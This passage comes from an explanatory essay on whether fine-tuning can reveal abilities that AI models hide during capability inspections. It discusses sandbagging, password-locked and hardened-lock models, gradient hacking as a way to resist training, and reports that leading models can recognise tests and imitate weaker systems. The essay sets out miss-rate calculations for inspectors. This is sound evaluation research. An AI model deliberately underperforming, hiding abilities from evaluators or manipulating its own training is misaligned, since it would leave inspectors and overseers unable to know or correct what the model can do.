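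People can partly make up for being slower or less able than the model by taking more time. Clymer notes that a person can spend a week writing or judging something that a model produces in five minutes, and expects that models' general superiority may become a problem only when they are far beyond human level. But a model can have a particular advantage much earlier. It might identify the owner of an anonymous social media account from the writing style, and use the identification in a way no hurried tester would think of. An expert grading an intrusion could give the same step a low mark because it looked like a lucky guess.

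The best method for a model may also be one that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts would check less often and might do worse. If its score stayed low, the demonstrations could be the reason.

Network intrusion is one of the more favourable cases, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, proposes that if a model can do a task and someone can check whether it has, existing training methods can get the model to do it. The hypothesis allows rare exceptions and excludes wildly superhuman models. Its example is a computer that only a successful hacker could make display a blue banana, so someone can check the result without knowing how to break in.

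The hypothesis is hard to test because it depends on what "capable" means. If it means that a little fine-tuning would bring the ability out, the hypothesis is true by definition and can't support an evaluator's upper bound on what the model can do. If it means that the model would succeed under some prompt that nobody has found, the hypothesis makes a real prediction, and the hardened locks look like exceptions to it. Also, an evaluator who can only check answers can't train a model that never produces a correct one.

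Redwood Research is less optimistic in its analysis of strategic underperformance. It expects training to easily stop models from sandbagging in some domains but sees little hope in others. An inspector therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of ability that an agreement limits. A method that recovers hidden programming skill may be useless for judging biological research plans, where nobody can quickly check the result.

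### Whether training removes what it penalises

A training run may penalise a model for holding back and still fail to stop it. The simplest reason is that the run was too short or badly set up. Greenblatt and colleagues struggled to get PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, working on their locked models, although simpler methods succeeded on two tasks. An evaluator who had tried only PPO could have blamed the model for a fault in the training.

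Fine-tuning may also fail to reveal that a model is holding back if it does so rarely. If a model deliberately fails one training task in 100, correcting this would raise its average score by only one point, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Such rare failures are harmless if the agreement limits the average score, but they matter a great deal if a single success on the wrong task would be dangerous.

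Some abilities may not come directly from training. Clymer imagines a model that keeps learning as it works, by updating an internal memory. Its developers train it on jobs lasting days, and it can then learn over a month as well. They may have no practical way to train on month-long jobs, so if the model hid this ability, further training might not recover it. An inspector with 30 days could hardly test for the ability, let alone train the model to show it.

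### Deliberate interference and ordinary failures

A model might also manipulate how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) gives the absence of gradient hacking as the key assumption behind supervised fine-tuning on tasks drawn from the same pool as the test. A test without training instead assumes that the model does not game it, and a test with reinforcement learning assumes that the model tries its best strategies.

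Training adjusts weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. In Hubinger's example, a model commits itself to failing badly on the training task if it notices that its goal has changed. Any small change to the goal would then increase its errors, so training would not change the goal. This strategy would require the model to predict how changes to its own weights would affect its behaviour. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that testers can probably trust supervised fine-tuning until models are well into the superhuman range. The main exceptions are models that can edit their own weights or record their commitments in a database.

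Clymer replies that ordinary failures are the bigger worry. The model may work better by methods that humans wouldn't demonstrate, there may be too few demonstrations, or training may be unable to teach the ability. Hubinger and Clymer are partly discussing different cases. Hubinger assumes that the training and test tasks come from the same pool, and much of Clymer's argument is about how rarely testers can arrange that.

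The experiments so far fit Clymer's view better. Evaluators have missed hidden abilities because they used weak demonstrations, trained on the wrong task, chose a poor learning rate or ran out of time. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a later post about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), says that convincing evidence of gradient hacking is still lacking.

The post argues that gradient hacking would be hard for current models, because even developers find it hard to make a model resist training. TAR's developers could adjust every weight directly and had full control of the data, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid their safeguard. A model can affect training only through its outputs and internal activity, so it should do worse. The post concedes that better safeguards may come, and Rosati's team has since rewritten a model's weights so that the model collapses under ordinary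 fine-tuning. This somewhat weakens the argument, though it doesn't show that a model could do the same to itself.

Hubinger's confidence in supervised fine-tuning applies to a developer testing its own model, but not to someone testing a foreign model whose owner has prepared the weights to defeat the test.

### The inference in numbers

How far a failure should reassure the inspector depends on two probabilities. Let h be the inspector's probability, before the fine-tuning, that the model has a hidden ability above the limit. Let m be the miss rate, the chance that the fine-tuning would fail to reveal such an ability. If a model without the ability always stays below the limit, then after a failure

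probability of a hidden ability = (h × m) / (h × m + 1 − h)

Suppose h is 30%. If the method misses 5% of hidden abilities, a failed attempt lowers the probability to 0.015 / 0.715, or about 2%. If the method misses half, a failed attempt lowers it only to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. The table gives more examples. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for a leading model.

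| Probability before the attempt | 5% miss rate | 26% miss rate | 50% miss rate | 90% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 60% | 7% | 28% | 43% | 57% |

At a miss rate of 90%, a failed attempt hardly changes the estimated probability that the model has the capability. An evaluator who wanted to lower that estimate from 30% to below 5% would need a miss rate of about 12% or less. Lowering it from 60% to below 5% would require a miss rate of about 3.5% or less.

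Repeating the attempt helps only if the new attempt could succeed where the first one failed. Two independent attempts that each miss half of hidden abilities would together miss a quarter, so if both failed, an initial 30% probability of a hidden ability would fall to about 10%. If both always failed on the same models, the second would provide no further evidence. Real attempts probably fall between these cases, since similar attacks tended to fail on the same models in the experiment by Che's team.

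The starting probability also needs evidence. Clymer suggests checking whether the model can think of sandbagging strategies, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it does worse on hard questions than on easy ones, as honest models do. A model that holds back on a few tasks may produce an odd pattern of scores, while holding back on many gives training more chances to remove the habit.

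In January 2025, Clymer thought models could not yet carefully target their sandbagging. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that leading models had many of the skills needed to do so, such as recognising tests and imitating weaker systems.

A normal pattern of scores is also poor evidence against a lock that the owner installed. The team that prepared Cedar trained it to match the probabilities a weaker model gave to each token, and the evaluators found nothing suspicious in its answers. A starting point of 30% might be too low if a state has announced that its model is just below an agreed limit and would lose a lot by exceeding it.

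### Estimating the miss rate with locked models

An inspector can estimate the miss rate by having the team run the same fine-tuning procedure on locked models with a known hidden ability, then measuring the share of those models whose ability the team fails to recover. The team should not know which models are locked, or it may try harder on those.

Suppose the team recovers the ability in all ten cases. The true miss rate could still be well above zero, because a method with a miss rate of m recovers all ten with probability (1 − m)^10, which is about 5% when m is 26%. The ten successes therefore rule out miss rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the team initially thought there was a 30% chance that the model under inspection had a hidden ability, a failed attempt with a 26% miss rate would lower that chance to about 10%.

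The inspector would need about 30 recoveries without a failure to bring the ceiling on the miss rate down to 10%, and 59 to bring it down to 5%. One miss in ten would raise the ceiling from 26% to 39%. Small locked models are cheap enough to test in these numbers, but for a model as large as Kimi K3, 59 week-long runs at about $108,000 each would cost over $6 million and take more than a year on one cluster.

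Published results are far from that standard. In the UK institute's experiment, one demonstration recovered the hidden ability of both locked models, but two successes out of two are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%. The evaluators themselves did worse than the method because they ran out of time and missed Oak, one of the two models. An inspector needs to know how often the whole team misses a hidden ability when working to a deadline, rather than how often the method misses one at its best.

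The calculation also assumes that the test models are independent and that the model under inspection resembles them. Ten copies of one model with ten different passwords are closer to one test than to ten. Even the two kinds of lock that Niyigaba and colleagues tested were related, since the second added circuit-breaking to the first.

Even a varied test set may give the wrong miss rate. Suppose a method misses 5% of ordinary locks and 90% of hardened ones. If the test set has nine ordinary locks for every hardened one, the average miss rate is 13.5%. But an owner who wanted to deceive the inspector would choose a hardened lock, so the relevant rate would be 90%. When the owner may be hostile, the inspector should use the miss rate for the hardest lock the owner could plausibly build.

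Clymer notes other limits. The model under inspection may hold back in a way that differs from anything researchers have built. Researchers also can't build a test for an ability they have never brought out in any model, because they wouldn't know what full recovery looked like. Repeated success on familiar abilities gives little assurance about an unfamiliar one.

Clymer, however, argues that a good theory reduces the need for perfect test models. If training removes whatever makes the demonstrations harder to fit, it should work regardless of how the model holds back, and a few very different test models could confirm this. The results for the ordinary locks fit the theory. The results for the hardened locks count against it, because training left one team's version mostly locked even though the demonstrations penalised the bad answers.

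### What makes a failure more informative

A failed attempt is most informative when the same procedure has just succeeded on a similar model. The best control is a locked copy of a model of about the same size, trained by similar methods and locked on the same kind of task. If the inspector's team raises that copy's score from 20% to 60% but can't raise the inspected model's score above 22%, poor demonstrations and faulty software become less likely explanations. The team has to run the same search for good settings on both models, because settings that work on one may fail on the other.

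Before an evaluator concludes that fine-tuning has failed, the score should have stopped rising with both longer training and more demonstrations. If it rises from 20% to 22% with 100 demonstrations and to 27% with 200, the evaluator has stopped too early. A flat curve at one learning rate isn't enough either, since fine-tuning had little effect on the TAR model at the lowest rate but worked at the others.

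A general exam is an easy way to check that the training hasn't damaged the model. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, when a model's score on a general exam fell by at least 10%, its scores on tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions also fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

Using several independent sets of demonstrations makes it less likely that a failure is due to one bad set. Casper and colleagues cite many studies in which the choice of fine-tuning data strongly affected whether an attack succeeded. The sets should differ in who wrote them and how they approach the tasks. Five hundred solutions from one teacher model share its habits, and if those habits don't suit the model under inspection, it may fail to learn from any of them. Casper and colleagues add that no one yet knows which variations are essential and which are redundant,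 so an inspector can't make a complete list of the variations to try in advance.

The model should have the tools its owner would give it. *Frontier Lag* notes that models that fail without tools or solved examples often succeed with better support. An inspector might therefore fine-tune the model with a command line, a browser and software for working in many steps, and give it many attempts at each task. If the model still failed, that would be much stronger evidence that it can't do the task.

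Finally, the score after training should be well below the limit. With the recovery fraction that researchers use for locked models, the model's true score would be

true score = score before training + (gain from training / fraction recovered)

In our example, training raised the score by two points, from 20% to 22%. If that was only 19% of the hidden ability, the highest share recovered for the reconstructed hardened lock, the true score would be about 20 + 2 / 0.19, or 31%. For the true score to exceed the 50% limit, the hidden ability would have to be more than 30 points, and training would have to have recovered less than 7% of it.

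Now suppose the same model reaches 45% after training. That is still below the limit, but the gain is 25 points, and the true score exceeds 50% if training recovered less than 83% of what was hidden. Training often recovers less than that, even in successful experiments. An agreement that treated 22% and 45% as equally good passes would ignore most of what the inspector learned.

A wide margin protects against partial recovery, but if a lock blocks recovery completely, any true score is possible. Evaluators therefore have to use the controls to show that complete failure is rare.

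### When the result expires

A result applies only to the weights that were tested. If the owner trains the model further, even for an innocent reason, the inspector has to test it again. The inspector can record a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would no longer match if anyone altered them, but this only helps if the owner later lets the inspector check which weights are in use.

The result can also become outdated while the weights stay the same, because training methods and the software around models keep improving. Clymer recommends that developers approximate a changing situation as a series of fixed periods and repeat their tests in each one. This works if the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. If the weights are public, nobody can recall the model after such an improvement. A foreign inspector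 can't see what the owner of a closed model is doing with it between visits, so the inspection agreement has to set the time between visits in advance.

The margin gives a rough way to choose that period. In our example, the upper end of the confidence interval is 31%, 19 points below the limit. If better methods had recently been raising comparable models' scores by five points a month without changing their weights, the result would hold for less than four months. Past progress might be a poor guide, so a shorter period would be more cautious. An agreement could also require an early test if the owner acquired a much stronger model to teach with, or if new tools made long intrusions easier.

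Evaluators also have a reason to keep their locked models and continue testing them. If someone builds a new lock that the original procedure can't open, evaluators have to raise their estimates of the procedure's miss rate and of the probability that earlier evaluations overlooked something. Every capability ceiling that relied on that procedure then becomes less certain, including those for models whose weights have not changed.
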